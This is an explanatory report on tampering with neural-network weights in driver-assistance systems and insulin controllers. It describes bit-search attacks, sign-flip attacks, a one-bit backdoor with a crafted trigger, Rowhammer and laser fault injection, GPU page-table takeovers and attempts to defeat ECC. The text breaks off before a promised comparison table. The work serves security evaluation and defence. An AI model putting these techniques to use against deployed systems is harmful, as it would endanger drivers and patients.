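# Security of AI in medical devices and autonomous vehicles against weight tampering and fault injection

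## How medical devices and vehicles store and run a trained model

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned from examples, called weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Cars use neural networks to find lanes and other vehicles in camera images. Medical devices use them to analyse scans and heart recordings, and researchers have begun to test them as controllers that dose drugs. The weights are stored in ordinary computer memory, so anything that changes the memory can change how the product behaves. The cause may be a random hardware fault, which is an unintentional error with a physical cause, or weight tampering, which is the deliberate change of a deployed model's weights. Engineers study both by fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors in memory or computation and observing the result. Attackers can use the same technique.

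Each unit of a network multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds a bias b and applies a simple function f to the total:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The network's parameters are its weights and biases. Training sets them, and in most products they then stay fixed, so the device does the same arithmetic on every input.

### A lane-keeping system

openpilot, an open-source driving assistant from the company comma, steers and controls the speed of around 300 car models while the driver supervises. Its code is public, which makes it a favourite of researchers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, chose it because they know of no other open-source system of this kind in production.

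A vehicle maker normally sends out a new model inside a signed update file. The signature is a number that the maker computes from the file with a secret key, and the vehicle checks it with a matching public key. comma's set-up procedure is more open and lets users enter an address for custom software, according to the *openpilot* README. The device writes the file to flash memory, which keeps its contents without power.

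At start-up the processor copies the weights from flash into working memory (DRAM), which is much faster but loses its contents when the power goes off. Zhao and colleagues describe a network with tens of layers and millions of parameters, all held in DRAM while it runs. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor, fetches the weights in blocks and carries out many multiplications at once. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, an unofficial reading of the code by kvynlim, reports that openpilot runs its model on 20 camera frames a second. The model outputs numbers that describe the lane's shape, the distance and speed of the car ahead, and the path to follow. Control software converts these into steering and acceleration commands and sends them to the steering motor, engine and brakes over the CAN bus, the wiring that a car's control units share.

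openpilot now relies less on conventional software between the network and the steering wheel than it did in version 0.8.9, which Zhao and colleagues tested. That version passed the network's path through model predictive control (MPC), an algorithm that repeatedly solves for the best next few seconds of commands and smooths them. comma's 2025 release notes, *openpilot 0.10*, report that the company removed MPC from steering. In the 2026 release, *openpilot 0.11*, a small network produces the driving actions from the last two seconds of video, and the lane lines are only for display. Test results from the older design may therefore overstate or understate the vulnerability of the newer one.

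Commands reach the car through a separate microcontroller, the panda, which works independently of the neural network. It blocks commands when the driver brakes and limits their strength. In an older post, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, comma claimed that for this reason none of the system's functional safety depends on the neural network. According to the company's *Safety* page, the steering limit means the system needs 0.9 seconds of full actuation to move the car one metre sideways. At 35 mph the car covers about 14 metres in that time. The limit slows the effect of a wrong command but leaves the driver to correct it, so comma's claim holds only if the driver is paying attention during those 0.9 seconds.

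### An insulin-dosing controller

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and too much can be as dangerous as too little. *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021) describes automated systems in which a sensor worn on the body sends glucose readings to an algorithm on a smartphone or on the pump itself. The algorithm computes a dose and the pump delivers it.

The algorithm is usually not a trained network. *Advancements in Insulin Pumps*, a review, lists three approaches: MPC, a simpler feedback method called PID control, and fuzzy logic, which applies hand-written rules to varying degrees. But researchers at the University of Virginia have trained a network to imitate their MPC algorithm. *UVA Study Adds Artificial Intelligence Software to Artificial Pancreas* (Swenson, 2024) reports a trial in which 15 adults used each version for 20 hours. Their blood sugar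 stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original, and the network needed a sixth of the computation.

Computation matters because a pump has a small processor and a small battery. The network in AIDANET, a later system from the same university, takes 11 Kb of storage, down from about 3,500 Kb in the previous version, according to Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports the trial, which had only six adult participants, and gives the purpose as running on existing hardware. A consent form from the University of Virginia names Tandem, a pump manufacturer, as sponsor of an AIDANET study, so industry is interested. Patients cannot yet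 buy a pump with fully automatic dosing of any design. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, another manufacturer, aims to launch its system in 2028.

If the network runs on a phone, its weights take much the same route as in the car, from flash to DRAM to processor. On a small microcontroller the route is shorter. In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) worked with a chip that has 128 kB of flash and no separate accelerator. The processor reads each weight straight from flash when it needs it. If "Kb" means kilobytes, AIDANET's network would fit in that flash more than ten times over, and its predecessor would not fit.

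Insulin pumps also have fallbacks, but these respond to missing data. A comparison by ADCES (2026), the association of US diabetes educators, describes what several systems do when sensor readings stop. Tandem's pumps, for example, return to a pre-programmed rate. A corrupted network that still output a believable dose would not trigger this fallback.

### Number formats

The effect of a bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse, depends on the device's number format. Training usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base two, with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. A 16-bit float has 5 exponent bits and 10 digit bits. An 8-bit integer has no exponent. It ranges from −128 to 127, and the device also stores a step size s, so that a weight is approximately s times the integer.

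Quantisation converts parameters to fewer bits, most often from 32-bit floats to 8-bit integers. The developer picks a step size s so that the largest weights just fit in the integer range, divides every weight by s and rounds. The network loses a little precision, takes a quarter of the memory and can run on integer arithmetic, which takes few resources on small chips. The table shows what one bad bit flip does to a weight of 0.5 in each format, with a step size of 0.01 for the integer.

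| Format | Memory for a million weights | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit (floats) or the sign bit (integer) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 4 MB | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit float | 2 MB | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 1 MB | −0.78 |

A flip of the lowest digit bit in the 32-bit float would change the weight by less than a ten-millionth. Most flips in a float are similarly close to harmless, but a few change the weight enormously. Quantisation prevents these large changes, because no flip can move an 8-bit weight by more than 128 steps. This helps more against accidental flips than against an attacker who chooses the bits, since a few well-placed flips can still ruin an 8-bit network. The step size is also a stored number, and an error in it rescales every weight that shares it.

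### Four ways to alter a model

An attacker can replace the model file, change the copy in working memory, disturb the computation, or alter the program code around the model. These attacks differ in the access they need and in how long their effects last. In the table, co-location means the attacker's program runs on the same machine or chip as the victim's model.

| Target | Access needed | Duration | Signature check at start-up |
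|---|---|---|---|
| Model file in flash | Update channel, or physical access to the storage | Until someone installs a clean file | Catches it, if the signature covers the model and the attacker lacks the key |
| Copy in working memory | Co-location, or physical access | Until the device reloads the model | Misses it |
| Computation | Usually physical access | One read or calculation, unless the attacker repeats it | Misses it |
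| Surrounding code | Update channel, physical access, or co-location plus a software flaw | Until reinstallation or restart, depending on where the code sits | Catches changes in flash only |

Replacing the model file gives an attacker the most control, because they can take their time training a complete substitute that drives or doses normally except in situations they choose. On a closed product, the attacker needs the maker's signing key, a flaw in the signature check, or access to the maker's build system. Openpilot is designed to let the owner replace the file.

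A change in working memory has a narrower effect and leaves the file in flash intact. Zhao and colleagues study this case. An attacker with full control of the operating system can write new values directly, but one without it needs a hardware weakness such as Rowhammer.

Dumont and colleagues disturbed a network's computation by opening the chip's packaging and firing a laser at the flash memory while the processor was reading a weight. The processor received a wrong value, but the stored value didn't change, so the next read without a laser pulse would have been correct. To sustain the effect, they had to fire every time the processor loaded a weight they wanted to alter. The attack requires a laboratory and physical access to the device, so it suits a security evaluator, or a thief with a stolen pump, better than someone who wants to harm a patient at a distance.

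The surrounding code prepares the network's inputs, runs its arithmetic and limits its output. Dumont and colleagues describe earlier work in which a laser made an 8-bit microcontroller skip instructions in a network's activation functions, the f in the equation above. The attack left every weight correct, so checking only the weights would not have detected it.

### Faults in memory and the standard protections

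Random hardware faults can occur without an attacker. A neutron from cosmic radiation, or a particle from slightly radioactive packaging, can knock loose enough charge in a memory cell to flip its bit. This doesn't damage the cell, and rewriting it corrects the error. Low supply voltage, heat and ageing also cause errors, some of them permanent. Engineers measure the rate of such failures in FIT, the number of failures per billion hours of operation. If a part had a rate of 100 FIT, a single owner would almost certainly never see it fail, but a million cars with one such part each, running 400 hours a year, would have about 40 failures annually.

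Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness of DRAM, which stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading one row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and a program that reads the same rows very often between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit. The program needs no permission to read or write the victim's memory. However, only some cells in a given chip are weak enough to flip, and the victim's data must lie in one of them. Rowhammer also does not work on a microcontroller that reads its weights from flash. Dumont and colleagues used a laser on such chips because the Rowhammer work covers only machines with DRAM.

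ECC, or error-correcting code, adds check bits to each word of memory, typically 8 for every 64 bits of data. The common version corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. If three or more are wrong, it may miss the error or change the word to another wrong value, and researchers have built attacks that exploit this. Zhao and colleagues inject two flips at a time, reasoning that standard ECC cannot correct a double error, but this is true only if both flips are in the same word. Their search picks the bits one after the other from the 100 most influential weights, and the procedure they describe does not require both bits to be in the same word. ECC would correct two flips in different words as two single errors. If both are in the same word, the memory controller reports the error, and the device reloads the model, shuts down or carries on, depending on how the maker programmed it.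 Many cheaper devices have no such ECC.

Secure boot checks the software before it runs. The chip starts from a small program that nobody can rewrite, which verifies the signature on the next program, which verifies the one after that, up to the application. The chain covers the model only if the maker included it; a product that treats its weights as ordinary data may check the code but load the weights unchecked. These checks happen only at start-up. *5 Automotive Functional Safety Insights for Modern Vehicles*, from the chip-design company Synopsys, claims that secure boot and dedicated security chips ensure that only untampered software can operate in a vehicle's control units, which is fair for start-up but wrong for the rest of the journey.

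Suppose a car's device verifies the signature on the model file in flash at startup and copies the weights into DRAM. If a bit flips in the copy during the drive, the AI accelerator from then on uses a weight that the maker never signed. Checking the file again would not reveal the error, because the file in flash is unchanged. When the driver switches off the car, the DRAM loses its contents, and the next start loads a clean copy. No evidence of the fault remains unless the device logged its memory errors. To catch the flip while it matters, the device has to check the copy in DRAM repeatedly during the drive.

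### Why embedded products are exposed

A model in a data centre runs on servers behind locked doors, usually with error-correcting (ECC) memory, and the operator can replace the hardware every few years. Cars commonly stay on the road for more than a decade, and insulin pumps stay in use for several years. The protections that the maker chose at the design stage must therefore withstand attacks that researchers publish long afterwards, and the maker often cannot upgrade the hardware.

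Physical access to these systems is also common. The owner keeps the device or vehicle at home, and a mechanic, hospital technician or thief may have access to it too. An attacker can buy a second-hand unit of the same make and model, open it and practise for months before approaching the real target.

Limited memory and processing time restrict how a device can protect its model, but a small model is easier to protect. An insulin pump chip with 128 kB of flash has little room for elaborate protection, but it can store two copies of an 11 kB network and check the network in a fraction of a second, and insulin systems typically adjust the dose only every five minutes. A car has a harder task because it has to check millions of parameters while the accelerator is using the same memory to process 20 frames a second.

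Persistence makes each of these problems worse. A wrong weight in working memory stays there, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and enters the calculation for every frame that follows, whereas an error in a camera image disappears with the next frame. At 20 frames a second, a weight flipped ten minutes before the end of a trip is used in 12,000 runs of the network. Many flips will never produce a dangerous output, and others will do so in only some runs. But a pump or phone may go for weeks without a restart, and at one dose decision every five minutes, a single flipped bit could affect 288 decisions a day.

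## How much damage a few changed bits do in laboratory tests

A flipped bit can stay in a device's memory for days, and whether it does any harm depends mostly on which bit it is. Most of the evidence on this comes from software tests, in which researchers change a few bits of a trained network's parameters and count how many test images it still classifies correctly. Because the tests need only an ordinary computer, researchers have run them on dozens of networks. The tests don't involve attacking any hardware, and they assume that an attacker could flip the same bits in a real device.

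The tests often use two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of object, so a network that guesses at random is right 10% of the time. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, which lowers that figure to 0.1%. A network has collapsed when its accuracy falls to about the level of random guessing.

### The arithmetic of a single flip

A 32-bit float has the value

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

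where the exponent is a whole number that takes up eight bits. The weight 0.5 equals 2⁻¹, so its exponent field contains 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of those bits gives 11111110, which is 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The same flip multiplies almost any weight smaller than 1 by 2¹²⁸, so even a weight of 0.001 ends up at about 3.4 × 10³⁵.

Flipping any of the other 31 bits of 0.5 is much less dangerous. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1. The six exponent bits in between are 1s, so flipping any one of them shrinks the weight to 0.125 or less. Flipping one of the 23 digit bits raises it to 0.75 at most. A random flip in this number therefore has a one in 32 chance of producing a huge value.

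An 8-bit integer uses two's complement, in which the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping the last bit instead gives 4. If each integer step represents 0.01, the first flip changes a weight of 0.05 to −1.23 and the second changes it to 0.04.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) set each layer's quantization step size according to its largest weight, so even the worst flip changes a weight by only slightly more than the size of that largest weight. The layer already has a weight of about that size, so another one in the wrong place does not necessarily ruin the network's accuracy.

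### Why most flips do nothing

A unit in an image network may add up hundreds or thousands of products, so a moderate error in one of them barely changes the total. Later layers reduce the error's effect further. The network picks the class with the highest score, so its answer changes only if the error raises a wrong class's score above the right one's. Rakin and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point.

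Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped the sign bits of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights in 48 ImageNet networks. Many of the networks showed no consistent loss of accuracy, but the paper lists 16 that lost at least half of their accuracy at 100,000 flips. In some small networks, 100,000 flips affect up to 8% of all parameters, according to the paper's first version, *No Data, No Optimization* (2025).

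A flip does more damage in a floating-point weight if it hits the top exponent bit. Rakin and colleagues report that a single such flip in a random weight made ResNet-18 malfunction. When Galil and colleagues flipped the top exponent bits of ten chosen weights, ResNet-18 lost 99.9% of its accuracy, but EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, lost only 37%. One possible reason some networks withstand these flips better is that a huge weight often pushes a unit's total far below zero. Many networks turn negative totals into zero or nearly zero, so the network would lose only that unit.

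The damage also depends on which layer the changed weights are in. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 bits in only the first layer of VGG-16, an older classifier, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of random guessing, while 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. An error in the first layer passes through every later layer and can grow as it does. ResNets seem to be an exception, since their harmful bits were spread fairly evenly across the layers, perhaps because these networks have connections that skip layers.

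Quantised networks also have a weak spot that the figures for random flips don't show. They keep a few parameters in a higher-precision format, most often the biases, which are commonly 32-bit integers. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped one random bit at a time in six image and speech networks and measured the squared change in the output scores. A flip in a typical group of biases changed the scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights. In ResNet-18, the median flip in the high-precision parameters lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, compared with no loss for the median flip in the 8-bit weights.

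A bias has this much influence because the network adds it to every output of its channel, whatever the input. Flipping a high-order bit in a 32-bit integer also changes its value by millions of steps, compared with 128 for the top bit of an 8-bit integer. Between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks belonged to 8-bit parameters, so a cosmic-ray particle will rarely hit a bias. But an attacker can target biases deliberately, and Abumandour and colleagues built an attack that does this without any knowledge of the weights.

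### Searching for the worst bits

Before 2019, researchers who attacked stored parameters mostly targeted floating-point networks, which are easy to ruin. Rakin and colleagues wanted to know whether an attacker could also ruin a quantised network with few bit flips. ResNet-18 has about 93 million bits, too many to try every combination, so they developed progressive bit search.

The method needs a measure of damage. They used the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a target output. If B stands for the original weight bits and B̂ for the altered ones, the search tries to maximise

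L(f(x; B̂), t) − L(f(x; B), t)

while changing no more than a set number of bits. Here x is a batch of images, f is the network and t is the target. For t they took the undamaged network's own outputs, so the attacker needs some suitable images but not the correct labels for them.

The search picks one bit at a time:

1. It runs the images through the network and computes the gradient of the loss for every bit, an estimate of how much the loss would change if that bit changed.
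2. In each layer it takes the bit with the largest gradient, flips it if the flip would raise the loss, measures the actual loss and then restores the bit.
3. It compares the layers and permanently flips the bit that produced the highest loss.
4. It starts again with the damaged network, and stops when the accuracy has fallen far enough.

Step 2 tests the flip because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and a bit can only jump between 0 and 1. The attack recomputes the gradients in each round because the best second flip depends on the first.

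For ImageNet, Rakin and colleagues used batches of 256 images and counted the bit flips needed to reduce accuracy below 0.2%. The table gives the median of five attempts on networks with 8-bit weights.

| Network | Weight bits | Accuracy before | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 489 million | 56.1% | 17 |
| ResNet-18 | 94 million | 69.5% | 13 |
| ResNet-34 | 174 million | 73.1% | 11 |
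| ResNet-50 | 204 million | 75.8% | 11 |

After 13 chosen bit flips, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of pure guessing, while 100 random flips lowered it by less than one percentage point. This contrast is the paper's most important result because it means that testing with random faults, however many, is a poor way to estimate what a deliberate attacker can do.

On CIFAR-10, attacks on four smaller ResNets with 8-bit weights required 6 to 31 flips, depending on the attacker's random draw of images. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits made no clear difference. The largest of the four required more flips than the smallest, with a median of 18 versus 10 at 8 bits, but larger ResNets showed no such advantage on ImageNet.

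The attacker in this study has a full copy of the weights and can run the network and compute gradients, but has no access to the training data or process. These requirements are fairly modest for a mass-produced device. Every unit with the same software version normally carries the same weights, so a copy extracted from one unit works for all of them.

### Two sign bits

Galil and colleagues tried to remove most of the work still left to the attacker. The simpler of their two methods ranks the weights in the first ten layers by magnitude and flips the signs of the largest, without ever running the network. The attacker has to read and change the weights but needs no images or gradients.

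Image networks consist largely of kernels, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture to detect features such as horizontal edges. For these networks, the method also limits flips to one per kernel, because a second flip in the same kernel can cancel part of the first one's effect. Flipping the sign of a large weight w changes the kernel's response by −2wx, where x is the input at that position. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and an edge detector has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, so the changes from two flips can have opposite signs. In MobileNetV3-Large, a classifier designed for phones, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in the same kernel as the second reduced the loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel raised it to 94%.

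The second method feeds the network one random input, computes gradients once and combines them with the size of each weight. It still needs no real data.

The paper's best-known figure is that flipping two sign bits in ResNet-50 reduces its ImageNet accuracy by 99.8%. This reduction is relative, with accuracy falling from about 80% to less than 0.2%. The full results show that the figure comes from the second of the paper's two methods, although the abstract presents it right after describing both. With the first method, which never runs the network, two flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6.6% and ten flips reduced it by 52%. The paper's results for the first method are also inconsistent. Its comparison tables list a 99.7% reduction after eight flips, while the full results for the same network list 40.8%.

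ResNet-50 is thus a poor example of an attack that needs no computation, but other networks are better examples. A single flip chosen by size alone removed 97% of the accuracy of one of the vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and 94% of the accuracy of a version of ShuffleNetV2, which is small enough for mobile devices. With ten flips, either method removed more than 60% of the accuracy in over 40 of the 48 networks. A few networks lost much less, such as ResNet-152, which lost about a third.

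Galil and colleagues also tested networks that locate objects in a picture, a task closer to what a car does. One sign flip in Mask R-CNN reduced its average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects, from 0.38 to 0.01. In one picture, a damaged Mask R-CNN traced the outline of a dog correctly but mislabelled it, while a damaged YOLOv8, a faster detector, missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. A car that brakes for any obstacle might still brake if its detector mislabelled a pedestrian, but not if it missed the pedestrian entirely.

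If so few weights matter this much, a manufacturer could protect only those. To test this, Galil and colleagues ranked the weights with their own method, protected the highest-ranked ones, and then ran Rakin and colleagues' search for up to ten bit flips. The table shows how much of its accuracy each network lost.

| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of parameters shielded | About 1% shielded |
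|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

The results for the three larger networks are encouraging, because two quite different methods evidently pick out similar sets of weights as critical, and protecting those weights would take little memory. Galil and colleagues propose several options, including storing multiple copies of each critical sign bit and taking a majority vote. For 1% of ResNet-50's weights, two extra copies of the sign bits would need about 60 kB, compared with roughly 100 MB for the whole model as 32-bit floats.

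Galil and colleagues also write that shielding 1% nullifies the attack on every model they tried, but their own figures for MobileNet-V2 contradict this. That network was designed for devices with little memory and computing power, so the exception matters for embedded products. The test also assumes that the shield never fails. In a floating-point model, protecting only the sign bits would leave the exponent bits open to attack, and one well-chosen exponent flip reduced accuracy to zero in each of the three language models they tested.

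### A network that misbehaves on cue

A network whose accuracy has collapsed is easy to detect. A device could catch the failure by running a few known images at start-up and at intervals afterwards, and a driver would probably notice within seconds if a lane-keeping system's outputs became almost random. To avoid this, an attacker can try to insert a backdoor instead. A backdoored network works normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then gives the answer the attacker chose.

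Earlier methods of creating a backdoor by flipping bits needed tens or hundreds of flips, and they targeted quantised networks. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presented OneFlip, which needs only one flip in a network whose weights are 32-bit floats. It flips a bit of a weight in the last layer, where each weight connects a feature the network has detected to the score of one class.

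Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with a weight of 0.75. Flipping its lowest exponent bit doubles it to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the feature it multiplies is about 0.1, so the flip raises the weight's contribution to the class score from 0.075 to 0.15, too little to change the answer. The attacker then computes a faint pattern that raises the feature to 10. Adding that pattern to an image makes the contribution 10 × 1.5 = 15, which is enough for the model to choose the attacker's class.

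Bit flips do the most general damage in the early layers, but a backdoor needs a narrow effect. A last-layer weight affects only a single class. To check that such a weight could change without side effects, Li and colleagues set each last-layer weight of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in turn to values between 1 and 40. They recorded the normal accuracy and the share of images assigned to the chosen class when the weight's input feature was strong. They expected to find suitable weights because networks usually have many more parameters than their task requires.

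OneFlip picks the bit to flip and then designs a trigger to suit it. Earlier attacks mostly chose the trigger first and then searched for bits that would make the network respond to it, which is why they needed to flip so many.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs. On average, the backdoored networks assigned the attacker's label to 99.6% of images with the trigger, and their normal accuracy fell by 0.06%. If that figure is in percentage points, it means about six extra mistakes in 10,000 images, too few for an ordinary accuracy test to detect. Quantised networks, which store weights as small integers, are also vulnerable to a one-bit backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports an average success rate of 98.9% on these networks, with no average loss of accuracy.

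The attack is harder than the small number of changed bits suggests. The attacker must know the network's structure and weights and have a few ordinary images. They also need co-location and a weak memory cell where the chosen bit is stored. They then have to get the trigger into the input. For a car, that means putting a pattern in front of the camera that still works as distance and light change, or altering the image on its way to the network. An attacker who can alter the image may have easier ways to cause a crash.

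### Bits outside the weights

The studies above all changed parameters. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looked instead for vulnerable bits in the code that runs a network. Developers increasingly generate this code with a compiler, which translates a description of the network into machine code for a particular chip. The study examined 16 programs compiled from three network designs and three datasets with two common compilers, TVM and Glow.

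One study found an average of 16,599 vulnerable bits per neural network program, all of them outside the weights. The code determines which calculations the processor does and in what order, so one wrong bit can corrupt the computation for every input. In the study's attacks, an average of 1.4 flips reduced a network's accuracy to that of random guessing, and 71% of the attacks succeeded with a single flip. The attacker did not need to know the weights.

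The compiled programs for quantised networks were as easy to ruin as the others, although Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantised networks needed 2 to 23 times as many weight flips as float versions. This is to be expected, since the format of the weights has little to do with the format of the instructions. Checking only the weights would miss a flip in the instructions, just as it would miss the laser attack on activation functions.

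### Reaching the bits, and what lost accuracy means

An experimenter who edits weights in software can change any bit, which an attacker usually can't do. Galil and colleagues assume that the attacker can change the stored parameters directly. They give this as the limitation of their work, and expect the attack to be weaker where only part of the model can be changed. Rowhammer can flip only the bits stored in a memory chip's weak cells. Abumandour and colleagues calculate that on a module with very few weak cells, an attacker who has searched a gigabyte of memory has only a 0.26% chance of being able to flip a specific bit. Other modules have thousands of times as many weak cells, so the chance depends heavily on which memory the manufacturer bought.

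An attacker may also flip other bits by accident. *ROBBIN* (2026), a study of another backdoor attack, compared its method with OneFlip on three memory devices and found that OneFlip's results varied substantially between them. Stray flips sometimes landed in sign or exponent bits and reduced normal accuracy, which exposes the backdoor. The 0.06% figure applies to a network with exactly one changed bit.

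Benchmark accuracy is a poor measure of danger. It counts every mistake equally, so confusing two breeds of dog lowers the score as much as missing a pedestrian. Suppose stop signs make up 2% of a set of traffic-sign images, and a damaged network misreads all of them but nothing else. Its accuracy would drop by only two points, but it would be much more dangerous on the road than a completely failed network that the driver had switched off.

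Benchmarks also treat each image separately. A car's cameras capture the same sign in dozens of frames, and the car may have a map that shows the junction. It also passes the network's output through software that limits steering and braking. SecurityWeek illustrated the OneFlip result with an autonomous vehicle that mistakes a stop sign for a minimum speed sign, but Li and colleagues measured how a classifier labelled images, not how a vehicle would respond to a wrong label. Galil and colleagues also use autonomous driving to argue that their attack is a "far more potent threat" than manipulated camera images, but they did not test a driving system. Tests in which a damaged network controls a simulated car come closer to showing what a real vehicle would do.

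The benchmarks are even less informative for an insulin controller, because it outputs a dose rather than a class. A network whose doses were all 5% too high might do little harm. One that was nearly always exact but occasionally gave five times the right dose could kill someone, yet it would score far higher on a count of correct answers.

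## Whether such faults can be produced on real hardware

A researcher can change a bit in a test network with a line of code, but an attacker has to change it in the memory of someone else's machine. They can run a program on that machine that disturbs its memory, or apply equipment such as a laser to the chip. Researchers have damaged neural networks in both ways, on desktop computers, graphics cards and microcontrollers. None of the experiments below used a car's driving computer or a medical device, so their relevance to those products depends on how similar the hardware is.

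### DeepHammer

*DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) tested the 2019 bit search on a real computer, using Rowhammer on a desktop with an Intel i7-3770 processor and DDR3, a type of memory that was already old. The attacking program had no special permissions and could read the model file but not write to it. The paper assumed that the attacker knew all the weights.

The program first tested its own memory to find the weak cells, which took about five hours for each of the module's 16 banks, the separate blocks that make up a memory chip. It then searched the network for damaging bits that this memory could flip. Finally, it got the operating system to place the victim's weights over the weak cells and flipped the chosen bits. This last stage took less than ten minutes for every network.

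For 12 combinations of network and dataset, all with 8-bit weights, the search found that 2 to 24 bit flips were enough to reduce accuracy to about the level of random guessing. MobileNet-V2 needed only two. ResNet-18 needed 24 and ResNet-50 needed 23, about twice as many as in the 2019 software tests, which could choose any bit. Yao and colleagues also found that extra flips outside the chosen set reduced the damage, so hammering at random would not have worked.

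The desktop's memory was very weak, with about 600,000 flippable bits. To model better memory, Yao and colleagues repeated the search on four networks with only a fraction of those bits available. When one in a thousand was available, AlexNet and VGG-11 still collapsed, but VGG-16 and ResNet-20 did not. ResNet-20 has only 270,000 weights, which occupy few pages of memory, so an attacker has few places to target. Networks in small medical devices are often even smaller.

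Yao and colleagues found that when they damaged a network until it was no more accurate than guessing, it put almost every input into the same class, and they could choose which. In one test, 18 bit flips made ResNet-20 assign 99.6% of images to the class they had picked. A perception network that gave the same wrong answer for every frame could be more dangerous than one whose answers kept changing, because software that checks for erratic output would not detect it.

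### Graphics cards

DeepHammer attacked a computer's main memory, but large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), many of which have their own, faster memory called GDDR. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first Rowhammer flips in this memory, on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They tested four memory banks for 30 hours each and found eight weak cells. The same tests found none on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses a different type of memory, HBM.

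The researchers tested four of the eight memory cells on five image classifiers with weights stored as 16-bit floats. Two of the cells held the top exponent bit of a weight, and a flip in either reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 80.3% to below 0.1%. The other two held mantissa bits, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network, each on a different weight. With one of the cells, eight attempts were enough to remove over 99% of the accuracy on average.

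We can learn little from the experiment about 8-bit networks, whose weights have no exponent. The attack failed on 32-bit floats because none of the weak memory cells held a top exponent bit. The attacker's program had to share the GPU with the victim's, and the victim's software had to reuse freed memory in a predictable way. ECC had to be off, as it is by default on these cards. Turning it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. It also takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

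NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on ECC (The Hacker News, 2025). This was sensible advice at the time because all eight flips were single-bit errors, which ECC corrects.

By early April 2026, three groups had used the same kind of flip in a more powerful attack on the page table, the list a processor uses to translate a program's addresses into physical locations in memory. The page table also keeps programs apart, because a program can reach only the memory its table lists. If a flip makes an entry point to the table itself, the attacker's program can rewrite the table and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

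This removes the main difficulty of altering a model with Rowhammer, which is finding a weak cell under an important weight. One suitable flip in a page table lets the attacker rewrite every weight in the GPU's memory, or install a backdoor that needs thousands of changes. Wan reports in *GeForge* that a single flip was enough to get this access.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues used the same idea to reach the computer's main memory and take over the whole machine. GDDRHammer and GeForge both require the IOMMU to be off. The IOMMU is a hardware unit that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that GeForge also worked on the RTX 3060, a consumer card, where it caused 1,171 bit flips, compared with 202 on the A6000.

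The third attack works with the IOMMU on. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to gain full control of a computer with an A6000. They also changed one branch instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library held in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of neural networks that used the library from as much as 80% to 0% without altering any weights. They could also copy the weights of language models, which would give an attacker the knowledge that many other attacks require. NVIDIA told them that it might update its security notice.

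### The defeat of ECC

All of these attacks fail if ECC is on, because flips are too rare for two to fall in the same protected word. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) aimed to make flips common enough for this to happen. The table compares the five attacks on the A6000, using flip rates from that paper, all measured with ECC off.

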